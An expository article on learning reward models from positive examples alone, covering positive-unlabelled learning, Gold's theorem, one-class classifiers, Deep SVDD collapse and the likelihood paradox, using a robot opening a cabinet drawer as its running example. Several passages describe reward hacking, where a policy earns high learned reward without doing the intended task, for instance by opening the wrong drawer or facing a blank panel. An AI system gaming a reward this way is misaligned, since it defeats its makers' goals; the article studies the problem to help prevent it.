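# Learning Rewards from Positive Examples Alone

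## What does it mean to learn a reward from successes alone?

Learning a reward from positive examples is a machine learning problem in which every example shows an acceptable result. The examples may be photographs of a finished task, recordings of an expert at work or good answers to questions. The system uses them to build a reward model, a function that scores new results, and a training procedure then searches for behaviour that scores well. Since nothing is labelled as a failure, the system has to infer which results are unacceptable.

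People use examples because writing a reward by hand is slow. *Training Robots to Evaluate Robots* (Huang, Hu and Jayaraman, 2022) describes hand-written rewards as tuned combinations of many rules of thumb, sometimes with extra sensors installed only for training. It takes far less work for a user who wants a robot to open refrigerators to supply some pictures of open refrigerators.

A robot arm is told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) uses this task and counts an attempt as a success when the drawer ends up at least 54 mm open, as measured in a physics simulator. Suppose the robot's makers have no such measurement, only a few dozen photographs of the middle drawer open.

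### States, policies and rewards

A state is the situation at one moment, here the positions of the arm and each drawer. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a loop in which an agent (the robot) picks an action, the environment (the cabinet and everything around it) sends back an observation, and the agent picks again. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. A rollout is one recorded attempt at the task. For a tabletop robot, the recording typically consists of images from an outside camera and one on the robot's wrist, according to *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026).

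A reward is a number that the agent receives at each step, and reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that collects as much of it as possible. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, give the usual formula. The value of a policy π is the expected sum

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nothing else in the procedure refers to drawers. If the reward is wrong, the search optimises the wrong task just as diligently.

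A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into classes. In ordinary training it learns from examples of both classes, each with its label. A success classifier outputs the probability that a state or rollout is a success, and that probability can serve as the reward. *MURAL* (2021), a paper on learning from successful outcomes, states formally what the photographs provide. Write e = 1 for "the task is done" and s for a state. The photographs are samples from p(s | e = 1), the distribution of states given success. The reward should be p(e = 1 | s), the probability of success given the state. Bayes' rule links the two:

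p(e = 1 | s) = p(s | e = 1) · p(e = 1) / p(s).

Photographs of successes help us estimate only the first factor on the right. We need other information to estimate how common success is overall and how common the state s is among all the states under consideration.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data people use it on. It can happen because the surroundings change. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) give the example of a reward learned from demonstrations of packing a paintbrush, which may assign arbitrary values once there is modelling clay on the table. Training the policy also causes shift, because reinforcement learning steers the policy towards states that the classifier rates highly, and some of these may be missing from the classifier's training data (Stanford CS 224R lecture slides, *Learning Rewards*). *Off-Policy Corrected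 Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same problem in language models, where a reward model learns from one policy's answers and then scores the answers of a policy that moves further away during training. A policy that gets a high learned reward in this way, without doing what its makers wanted, is reward hacking.

### What a positive example can be

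The simplest positive example is a final state, such as one picture of the open drawer. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) argues that users can often provide such pictures much more easily than full demonstrations or programmed rewards. But a final state doesn't show how the robot reached it. A robot that jerks the drawer hard enough to strain its runners produces much the same picture as one that pulls gently. A picture may also not show part of the result. Huang and colleagues point out that a bottle with a slightly loose cap looks identical to one with a tight cap. Similarly, a photograph from the front would hardly distinguish a drawer open by 50 mm from one open by 54 mm.

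A whole demonstration of opening a drawer also contains the approach, the grasp and the pull. Opening the middle drawer of a cabinet is one of the tasks in LIBERO, a suite of simulated robot tasks, and *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) reports that each task there comes with 50 successful demonstrations. The frames of a demonstration have a natural order, because later frames are usually closer to completion. But Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *Dream2Reward* that a dropped object or a spilled liquid may match no stage of any successful recording, so it is hard even to define how much progress it represents. Keeping only the last frame of each demonstration turns the demonstrations into examples of final states.

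For a language model, a positive example is a good answer that somebody wrote or approved for a prompt. One good answer reveals little about which other answers are acceptable, since most questions have many acceptable answers and far more unacceptable ones.

### Why the failures are missing

Some failures are too dangerous or slow to collect. Khan and Madden (2013), in *One-Class Classification*, give the example of a monitor meant to detect faults in a machine. Measurements of normal operation are easy to get, but most of the possible faults have never happened, and waiting for them could ruin the machine or injure its operator. Robot failures are also hard to collect. Tian and colleagues contrast robots with language models, for which bad text is abundant and easy to generate. A bad robot rollout takes time and can break the hardware.

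*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, finds that failed and near-failed attempts are frequently thrown away or labelled only coarsely. Tian and colleagues attribute this to imitation learning, the dominant way of training robots, which favours expert recordings because it copies a demonstrator. They add that data on safety-critical failures in autonomous driving is largely proprietary. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot, lacks failure examples, according to Lee and colleagues.

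In other fields, nobody recorded the negatives. Bekker and Davis (2018) observe in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* that medical records list the diseases doctors have diagnosed and usually omit those the patient does not have. A record without a diabetes diagnosis is only weak evidence that the patient does not have the disease, because diabetes often goes undiagnosed.

Better record-keeping would fix some of this, but not the problem that failures vary. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe several ways in which a robot's behaviour can resemble success without achieving it, and all of them apply to the cabinet. The gripper can slip off the handle and complete the pulling motion empty, the arm can open the upper drawer, or the middle drawer can open and then slide shut. The researchers also warn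 that a model judging success can reject only the failed endings that its negative examples cover, unless it can work out the difference from the instruction. A hundred recordings of the arm opening the upper drawer might therefore do little to help the model reject opening the lower one.

### Three settings

People use "learning from positive examples" for three situations that differ in what the learner has besides the examples.

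In the simplest case, the learner has only the photographs. One-class classification, which draws a boundary around a class using only examples of that class, belongs here. The terminology is confusing because Khan and Madden use "one-class" broadly enough to include learners that also have unlabelled data or a few poor negatives. Bekker and Davis separate one-class classification from learning with unlabelled data, because the unlabelled data are used in the learning itself. A learner whose examples are all successes can still use outside knowledge. Dream2Reward learns its reward from successful recordings alone, but it relies on image and language encoders that stay fixed while the reward model trains.

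Suppose instead that the laboratory also has several thousand recordings of the same cabinet. The middle drawer opens in some of them and not in others, and nobody has marked which. Learning from this data is called positive-unlabelled (PU) learning. Bekker and Davis stress that an unlabelled item may be either a true negative or a positive that nobody labelled. The archive adds information about how often states occur in general, the p(s) in Bayes' rule, but it does not by itself reveal the class prior η, the share of true positives among the unlabelled examples. That share also depends on how the data were collected. If somebody picked the labelled successes out of the archive, fewer successes remain in it than if the photographs came from elsewhere, as *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) points out. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations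 and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applies PU learning to robots, using successful demonstrations and a fixed set of unlabelled attempts.

The learner may also control a robot. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) study this setting, in which the user supplies examples of successful outcomes and the agent gathers its own experience. A common method treats that experience as the missing failures and trains a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes the user's examples from the agent's own behaviour. But the agent's attempts are unlabelled examples, not known failures. Xu and Denil (2019) point out in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* that an improving policy begins to succeed, so its attempts become a mixture of successes and failures.

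An acting agent differs from an archive in two ways. First, the mixture of successes and failures changes as the policy trains. Luo and colleagues' starting policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts, and after training on the simulator's own record of completion it averaged about 31%, so a fixed estimate of η would have gone out of date. Second, the data depend on the reward, since the policy goes where the current reward is high. This makes reward hacking possible, but it also means that a mistaken high score tends to show up in the recordings, where an updated reward model can correct it.

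### Too generous or too strict

All the photographs show a drawer pulled out of a cabinet. A reward that gives full marks to any picture of a pulled-out drawer fits every photograph, but it also gives full marks to a robot that opens the upper drawer instead of the requested one. This is a false positive, a failure scored as a success. Luo and colleagues show this error in a reward model that was not trained on successes alone. The model scores a rollout that opens the upper drawer as high as one that opens the requested drawer.

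Suppose also that somebody took all the photographs on one afternoon, under the same lamp, with the same mug on top of the cabinet. A reward that requires the lamp and the mug also fits every photograph. If either is missing the next morning, the robot can open the correct drawer and receive no reward. Amin and colleagues describe a similarly narrow reward, learned when a person shows a robot how to pack art supplies, that amounts to "pack paintbrush".

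Xu and Denil identify both errors in existing methods. They call scores that are far too high in states with no annotations "reward delusions". The opposite error occurs when a discriminator uses an irrelevant feature to tell the expert's recordings from the agent's, and so gives the agent a low reward whatever it does.

Taken to the limit, each error produces a degenerate reward, one that fits the positive examples but cannot guide behaviour. If R(s) = 1 for every state, all policies earn the same reward. If R(s) = 1 only when s is one of the recorded images, practically all policies earn zero. Reinforcement learning cannot use either reward because it needs some policies to score better than others.

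Khan and Madden note that, with examples from only one side of the boundary, it is hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit around the data in each direction. A single reward can be too loose about which drawer is open and too strict about the lamp. Loosening it everywhere would fix the lamp error but make the drawer error worse.

Strictness is also easier to detect than generosity. To measure strictness, at least for conditions like those in the photographs, the robot's makers can hold back ten photographs, train the reward on the rest and count how many of the ten it rejects. No similar test exists for generosity because, as Khan and Madden explain, estimating the number of false positives requires examples from outside the class. Tian and colleagues raise the same objection to the proposal that reward models should output estimates of their own uncertainty, because calibrating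 the false-positive rate is extremely hard with positive data alone.

### Where the missing information comes from

Learning that the choice of drawer matters and the lamp does not requires something beyond the photographs. This can be an assumption about the shape of the class, for instance that successes lie close together and anything far from all the photographs is a failure. Unlabelled data can show which features are common everywhere, so that a lamp seen throughout the archive no longer counts as a sign of success. A demonstrator's choices are also informative. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, uses the fact that the person could have opened the upper drawer but left it shut. The agent's own attempts provide examples to contrast with the successes in places where the current reward is high, although some of those attempts will be successes too. Finally,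 engineers can create artificial failures, called synthetic negatives, by altering or relabelling successes, for example by pairing a video of the middle drawer opening with the instruction to open the upper one.

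## Can positive examples show what is undesirable, even in principle?

Let K be the set of acceptable outcomes, and suppose a reward model gives 1 to the outcomes it accepts and 0 to the rest. If the model rejects part of K, a positive example from that part can expose the error. But if it accepts all of K plus some failures, no positive example can expose the error, because every positive example lies in K. This is true even of a model that accepts every outcome.

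*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) describes this superset problem for a learner that keeps a list of candidate sets and crosses out those that conflict with the examples. Given enough examples, the learner crosses out any candidate that misses part of the target set K, but it never crosses out a strict superset of K, because every example from K also belongs to the superset.

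The learner could pick the smallest candidate still on the list. Whether that works depends on the initial list, and for some lists no strategy works.

### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold proved this in 1967, in a paper on language learning that treats a language as a set of strings. Gold's abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, distinguishes two ways of presenting a language. A "text" lists every string in the language at least once, in any order. An "informant" is a list of strings from inside and outside the language, each labelled as belonging or not. A text therefore contains only positive examples, while an informant also includes labelled failures.

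The learner receives items one at a time and, after each, guesses a language from a known collection. It identifies the language in the limit if, after some finite time, its guesses are all the same and correct. Nobody tells the learner when it has reached that point.

Now replace the strings with outcomes numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let the collection contain every finite set of outcomes, plus the set of all outcomes. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains why no learner can identify every member of a collection like this. An adversary picks the examples:

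1. It shows outcome 1 again and again until the learner guesses {1}.
2. It adds outcome 2 and repeats both until the learner guesses {1, 2}.
3. It adds outcome 3, and continues in the same way.

Suppose that at some stage n the learner never guesses {1, …, n}. The adversary then repeats those n outcomes forever, which makes {1, …, n} the true set, and the learner fails to identify it. If the learner instead guesses {1, …, n} at every stage n, every outcome eventually appears and the true set is the set of all outcomes. The learner then changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on a final one.

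The proof holds however the learner chooses its guesses. Johnson stresses this because several critics thought that a sensible bias would avoid the theorem. For example, a learner might switch from a large language to a smaller one contained in it whenever 1,000 sentences in a row fit the smaller one. This learner treats the absence of other sentences as evidence for the smaller language, but the adversary still defeats it.

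A collection can be learnable even if it is infinite. Johnson points out that a learner can easily handle infinitely many languages if no two of them share a sentence, because the first example identifies the language. The finite sets on their own are also easy to learn, since the learner can guess exactly the outcomes it has seen so far. Adding one infinite set to them makes the collection impossible to learn.

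### Telltales

In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that a collection of sets can be learned from positive examples exactly when every set in it has a telltale. A telltale for a set L is a finite set T of members of L such that no set in the collection both contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can guess L without any risk that the true set is a smaller one inside L.

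In the collection above, each finite set is its own telltale. The set of all outcomes has none, because any finite T is itself a smaller member of the collection. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) adds that the learner must have some way to obtain the telltales. The condition fails even for the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

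Some collections satisfy it despite the superset problem. Let L₁ contain all positive whole numbers, L₂ all multiples of 2, L₃ all multiples of 3, and so on. No example ever contradicts L₁. Yet {i} is a telltale for Lᵢ, because any Lⱼ that contains i must have j dividing i, and then Lⱼ contains all of Lᵢ. The learner only has to guess the greatest common divisor of the examples, an observation that *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) makes about a family of this kind. If the truth is L₆ and the examples begin 12, 30, 18, the learner guesses L₁₂, then L₆, and never changes its mind again. (Karbasi and colleagues present the multiples as an impossible case, but the collection meets Angluin's condition.)

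The worry about rewards is closer to a different collection, in which either every outcome is acceptable or exactly one is forbidden. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) studies sets of this form, with the integers ℤ as the outcomes and ℤ∖{i} as the set that leaves out only i. Any finite batch of examples fits ℤ, but it also fits ℤ∖{i} for every i that has not appeared, so ℤ has no telltale. An adversary can hold back one integer until the learner guesses that it is forbidden, then reveal it and hold back another.

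The same paper also covers learners that may make several guesses at once and succeed if one of them is right. For this collection two guesses are enough: "everything" and "everything except the first integer still missing". The paper describes another collection, also containing ℤ and sets with one integer missing, for which even two guesses fail. Where two guesses are enough, a robot's makers would still gain little from them, because they would not know whether the forbidden outcome exists.

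### Is checking easier than learning?

Karbasi and colleagues prove that checking whether a finished model makes mistakes is no easier than the task of Gold's learner, which has to identify the whole of K. They let K be the set of correct statements and G the set of statements that a language model produces. A detector receives examples from K one at a time and can check whether any particular statement belongs to G or to any of the candidate sets. After each example it has to output whether G lies entirely inside K, and it succeeds if its answers are correct from some point on. Such a detector exists for a collection of candidate sets exactly when that collection is identifiable in the limit.

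One half of the proof constructs a detector from an identifier. At step t, the detector checks the first t statements in a fixed list of all possible statements against the identifier's current guess for K. If it finds one that is in G but not in the guess, it reports an error. Once the identifier has settled on K, there are no more false alarms, and if G contains a statement outside K, the detector eventually reaches it and reports an error.

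The other half builds an identifier from a detector. The learner takes the first t candidates, drops those that conflict with the examples, and runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if it were a model's output. It guesses the first candidate that the detector finds does not go outside K. The examples eliminate candidates that miss part of K, while the detector eliminates strict supersets of K, which the examples could never rule out. Eventually, the first candidate to pass both tests is K itself.

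Labelled negatives make detection possible for every countable collection. In the second theorem, the detector receives a list of every possible statement, each labelled correct or incorrect, and reports an error when it reaches an incorrect statement that belongs to G. If G contains such a statement, the detector reaches it after finitely many steps, and if not, it never reports an error. The detector doesn't use the candidates in this procedure.

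The second theorem makes the strong assumption that the list eventually includes every failure and labels each one correctly. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether noisy labels would be enough. If the detector hasn't flagged anything, that means only that no failure listed so far has matched the model's output.

Both theorems apply to reward models if G is the set of outcomes the model accepts. G then lies inside K exactly when the model has no false positives. So if the collection of possible success sets isn't identifiable, no procedure that uses only successes can reliably determine, even in the limit, whether a reward model has false positives. This includes testing the model on held-out photographs of successes.

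Producing acceptable outcomes is easier than judging them. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that, for any countable collection of infinite sets, a learner with only positive examples can eventually produce only new members of the target set K. It can do this by staying well inside K, without learning where K ends. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that, for most collections and a large class of language models, no learner can both avoid incorrect outputs and come to cover all of K. Negative examples make it possible to do both. A robot that copies demonstrations closely has the easier task of producing acceptable outcomes, but a reward model must score whatever the policy tries, including outcomes near the edge of K.

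### When the tightest fit works

Gold's criterion requires the learner to identify the set exactly. Most machine learning requires only that the error be small with high probability, and under that standard some classes of sets are easy to learn from positive examples alone.

Suppose that the robot's makers care about where the gripper stops once the drawer is open, measured horizontally and vertically in front of the cabinet, and that the acceptable positions fill an upright rectangle R. The learner draws the smallest upright rectangle R′ that contains all the positive examples. *CS 395T Computational Learning Theory* (2005), a set of lecture notes, points out that R′ must lie inside R, so the learner never mistakes a failure for a success. It errs only by classifying successes inside R but outside R′ as failures.

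A short calculation shows how fast the margin shrinks. Along the inside of each edge of R, mark a strip just wide enough to hold a fraction ε/4 of all successes. If every strip contains at least one example, R′ reaches into all four, and whatever it misses lies within the strips. R′ then rejects at most a fraction ε of successes. The probability that m independent examples all miss a given strip is (1 − ε/4)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm/4). For four strips, the probability that at least one stays empty is at most 4e^(−εm/4). To keep this below δ, the learner needs

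m ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

The class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) give the same bound. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 40 × ln 80 ≈ 175.3. With 176 positive examples, the rectangle therefore has at least a 95% chance of rejecting no more than 10% of successes, and the learner needs no examples of failure.

The overlap of two upright rectangles is either empty or another upright rectangle. For any class closed under intersection in this way, the tightest fit is the intersection of all members that contain the examples, called the closure. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies this method to verifiers, which are models that judge a language model's reasoning and are closely related to reward models. The number of examples needed is proportional to (1/ε)(d + log(1/δ)), where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points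 that the class can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. For upright rectangles in the plane, d is 4.

The guarantee depends on the true set being in the class. For example, the gripper might be allowed to stop anywhere in an area 60 cm wide and 40 cm high, except for a patch 5 cm square where it would press against a glass panel. The successes lie all around the patch, so the smallest rectangle that contains them also covers the patch, and more successes never correct the error.

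Adding rectangles with a pocket cut out of them to the class does not solve the problem if the pocket can be anywhere and of any size. Every position without an example might then be inside a pocket, so the intersection of all the sets that fit the examples shrinks to the examples themselves. This replaces a reward that is too generous with the degenerate one that accepts only what the learner has already seen. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, state the general rule that learning from positives alone is possible exactly when the class of all finite intersections has a finite VC dimension. Rectangles meet this condition, but rectangles with pockets do not, because intersecting enough of them can cut out any finite set of points.

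If the pocket is at least 5 cm square, the makers can rule out every possible pocket by dividing the area into 384 cells of 2.5 cm by 2.5 cm and having an example in each. This is feasible for two measurements, but six measurements, each divided into 24 intervals, give about 191 million cells.

Few classes pass the test. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, describe the classical results as largely negative, since they rule out even half-planes, where the successes are all the points on one side of a straight line. For example, if 1,000 possible outcomes lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the other 999. A learner that has seen 20 examples must then decide how to treat the remaining 980. If it accepts most of them and one is forbidden, it will usually accept the forbidden one, which could account for half of all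 attempts. If it rejects most of them, it rejects nearly all the successes when nothing is forbidden.

Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis get around this by giving the learner unlabelled samples from a reference distribution that roughly resembles the real one. Suppose no group of outcomes is more than twice as common in the real distribution as in the reference distribution. A forbidden outcome that makes up half of real attempts must make up at least a quarter of the reference distribution, yet it never appears among the positives. Under a condition of this kind, every class with a finite VC dimension becomes learnable, even if the class prior η is unknown.

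All of these results measure the average error over a fixed distribution, which can hide a problem for rewards. Ben-David and colleagues consider learners that must answer with a member of the class itself. In one of their examples, the possible sets are {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} with i at least 3. If a learner has seen only 1s and 2s, the natural answer is {1, 2}, but this isn't in the class. The learner can instead answer {1, 2, i}, with i picked at random from a large number N of options. Any particular failure then has at most a 1 in N chance of being accepted, so the expected error is tiny. Used as a reward function, though, the same answer gives full reward to one arbitrary outcome, and reinforcement learning might well find it.

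### The size principle

Absence can count as evidence if the learner knows how the examples were chosen. Suppose one hypothesis allows 10 outcomes, another allows those 10 and 90 more, and the learner sees three examples, all among the 10. If the examples were drawn independently and uniformly at random from the true set, their probability is (1/10)³ under the smaller hypothesis and (1/100)³ under the larger one, so they favour the smaller hypothesis by 1,000 to 1.

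Cognitive scientists call this the size principle. For n independent random draws, a hypothesis h that fits all the examples has the likelihood

p(examples | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ,

where |h| is the number of outcomes it allows. The advantage of the smaller set grows exponentially with n. A learner that began by thinking the larger hypothesis 50 times more likely would still favour it by 5 to 1 after one example, but would favour the smaller one by 20 to 1 after three.

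The calculation changes if the outcomes came about in some other way and somebody merely confirmed that they were acceptable. Both hypotheses then fit the confirmation equally well, whatever the size of the set, so the ratio is 1 to 1 and the three examples favour neither. The examples look the same either way, so the learner cannot tell from them which calculation is right.

The assumption of random draws can be badly wrong for a set of photographs. Suppose 30 photographs of the open middle drawer were all taken on one afternoon with the lamp on. If the lamp would be on in half of all acceptable scenes, a rule that requires the lamp allows half as many outcomes as a rule that ignores it. The size principle then favours the lamp rule by 2³⁰ (over a billion) to 1. But the photographer made only one choice about the lamp, so the photographs are not 30 independent pieces of evidence about it.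 The size principle correctly treats the absence of upper drawers as evidence, but it also makes the reward far too strict about the lighting. Demonstrations raise a similar difficulty, because experts tend to repeat their preferred way of doing a task.

Random sampling doesn't by itself overturn Gold's result either. Kalavasis and colleagues replace the adversary with random draws, and most collections are still impossible to identify. They allow any distribution that gives each member of K some chance of appearing. An acceptable outcome may have a one-in-a-billion chance, so its absence from a thousand examples is very little evidence that it is unacceptable. The size principle, by contrast, assumes that all acceptable outcomes are equally likely, which is impossible if there are infinitely many, because their equal chances couldn't add up to one.

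### From infinite sets to reward models

The superset problem applies unchanged to real rewards. It doesn't depend on infinite sets, the order of the examples or the learning method.

Gold's theorem carries over less directly, because it needs an infinite collection of sets. There are only finitely many digital photographs of a given size, about 10 to the power 29,592 for 64 by 64 colour images with 256 levels in each of three channels. Any collection of sets of such images is therefore finite, so a learner can always identify the right set in the limit. This doesn't help in practice, because the learner might have to wait for a large share of all acceptable images to appear. Exact joint angles and forces vary continuously and don't form a countable list, so the results on rectangles and half-planes are more relevant to them.

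Johnson argues that the theorem has little bearing on how children learn language. The theorem requires a learner to succeed with every possible order of presentation, but children need to cope only with normal ones. Johnson compares it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic but causes no trouble for actual calculators. The objection is also reasonable for robots, since a user who photographs open drawers isn't choosing the pictures to mislead the learner. But reinforcement learning later introduces something like an adversary, because training pushes the policy toward high scores whether or not the outcomes deserve them.

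In another respect, Gold's criterion is too lenient because it sets no deadline. Johnson shows that almost nothing can be learned by a fixed deadline. A learner that must answer after n examples cannot reliably distinguish two sets that share some members, because the first n examples may all come from the overlap. A laboratory with a few dozen photographs has such a deadline.

Gold's criterion also requires an exact answer, but a reward rarely needs to be exact. It only has to be right about the outcomes the policy produces, though where success depends partly on chance, it must also get the probabilities right. A guarantee of small average error may not hold once training shifts the distribution of outcomes. The tightest fit is partly protected against this. If the true set belongs to the assumed class, the fitted set contains no failures, so the policy has no false positives to exploit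 even after the shift. The policy can still miss out on reward for a good outcome that lies beyond all the examples.

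## How can a boundary be drawn around successes with no other data?

Fitting the tightest rectangle works only if somebody knows beforehand that the successes form a rectangle. One-class classification usually makes a weaker assumption, that successes lie where the examples are dense. The most direct way to use this assumption has three steps:

1. Estimate a density p(x) from the examples, for instance by placing a small bump on each one and adding up the bumps.
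2. Choose a level t, such as the level that 95% of held-out successes exceed.
3. Accept x if p(x) ≥ t, and otherwise reject it.

The boundary depends heavily on the width of the bumps. With narrow bumps, it encloses only small regions around the examples. Wide bumps fill in every gap between the examples, including gaps that exist because the outcomes there are failures.

The method also leaves out p(s), the denominator in Bayes' rule, so it is reliable only if all states are about equally common overall.

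### A plane and a sphere

Only the boundary matters, so estimating the whole density is more work than necessary. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf et al., 2001) presents a method that directly finds a function that is positive inside the region and negative outside it. The method, called the one-class support vector machine (SVM), maps each input x to a point φ(x) in a space with many dimensions. It uses only a similarity between pairs of inputs, called a kernel, and never computes φ(x) itself. The popular Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With this kernel, all the mapped points lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, and a flat plane can slice off the part of the sphere where the examples are.

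To place the plane, the method solves

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

where n is the number of examples. It accepts x if ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ ≥ ρ. The first two terms push the plane away from the origin and up against the examples, which leaves little spare room on the accepted side. The slack ξᵢ measures how far example i falls on the wrong side, and the last term charges for it.

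Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, use a sphere instead. Their method (SVDD) looks for the centre c and radius R that solve

minimise R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The two methods are equivalent with the Gaussian kernel, as *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) notes. With enough examples, the boundary approaches a level set of the density.

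Suppose the sphere is fitted to 50 photographs with ν = 0.1, so that νn = 5. Reducing R² by a small amount lowers the objective by that amount, but raises it by a fifth of that amount for every photograph already outside the sphere. Shrinking the sphere therefore improves the objective until five photographs are outside. In general, ν is an upper limit on the share of examples outside the boundary and a lower limit on the share that are on or outside it. It reflects the share of examples the makers are willing to treat as mistakes or oddities, and does not set the false positive rate.

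The kernel's width has no such interpretation, and the results are sensitive to it. Ruff and colleagues chose the width that did best on a tenth of the test data, which included anomalies, and acknowledged that this gave the older method a small supervised advantage. Someone who has only successes can't tune the width this way.

### Deep SVDD and its collapse

A Gaussian kernel on raw images compares them pixel by pixel, so a slight movement of the camera can count for more than which drawer is open. Deep SVDD, the method that Ruff and colleagues propose, trains a neural network φ with weights W to produce better features. Its simpler version solves

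minimise (1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖W^ℓ‖²,

where W^ℓ are the weights of layer ℓ and the second sum discourages large weights. The distance from φ(x; W) to the centre c is the anomaly score. The hope is that the network can bring all the examples close to c only by finding out what they have in common.

There is an easier way to do it. If φ(x; W) = c for every x, the first term is

(1/n) Σ ‖c − c‖² = 0,

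and no network can do better. Every failure then lies at the centre too. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse. If the reward is closeness to the centre, a collapsed network pays every state the same, like the degenerate reward R(s) = 1. A labelled failure would rule this solution out, because its distance from c would have to be large, but the training data contain none.

Ruff and colleagues exclude the collapse by restricting the network:

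- The centre stays fixed during training, and it must differ from the output of a network whose weights are all zero. Otherwise the weights can go to zero and every input lands on c. They use the network's average output before training.
- The layers have no bias terms, which are constants added to a layer's output. A layer with zero weights and a bias gives the same output for every input, and later layers can turn that output into c.
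- The activation functions, which each layer applies to its result, have no bound other than zero. A sigmoid, for example, levels off at 1, so large weights can hold it there for every input, and it then acts as a bias.

These rules exclude the easy ways for the network to become a constant function, but they do not make it keep any particular distinction. If two networks give the same outputs for all photographs of the open middle drawer, the first term of the objective is the same for both, even if only one of them maps photographs of the upper drawer to different outputs.

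Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten categories. They trained on one category at a time and treated the other nine as anomalies. They measured AUROC, the probability that the model rates a random member of the category as more normal than a random outsider, so guessing gives 50%. Averaged over the ten digits, Deep SVDD scored 94.8% and the one-class SVM 91.3%. On the photographs, both averaged 64.8%. Deep SVDD scored 50.8% on birds, despite training on 5,000 pictures of them.

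*Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) replaces the restrictions on the network with a penalty based on injected noise. But *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as the first weakness of Deep SVDD. It adds that the method sets the centre and radius by rules of thumb, and that the resulting sphere can be far from the right one.

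### Why a high likelihood doesn't mean a familiar input

Modern generative models can estimate the density of whole images, which would seem to make the three-step method practical again. A normalising flow, for example, is an invertible network that turns an image x into a vector z with a simple bell-shaped distribution. The density follows exactly from

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|,

where the last term accounts for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around x.

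Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. New CIFAR-10 images scored 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where a lower score means a more likely image. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher than a typical new CIFAR-10 image. Two other types of generative model made the same error, and averaging five flows didn't help. Images of a single uniform colour scored best, at 0.59, so a robot with this likelihood as its reward might earn a high reward by pressing its camera against a blank panel.

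A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. It is about 10⁷⁰ times as likely as any particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails. But nobody will ever see it, because there are vastly more sequences with 600 heads. Nalisnick and colleagues find something similar in the images. The house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less, so they sit in the middle of the distribution, where density is high.

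A better model wouldn't necessarily fix this. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from a formula that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. Let P be the familiar distribution, Q the unfamiliar one and p the model. Then

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P),

where KL measures how badly the model fits a distribution and H (entropy) measures how varied the distribution is. Even with a perfect fit to P, which makes KL(P‖p) zero, the left side is negative if P is varied enough and Q simple enough.

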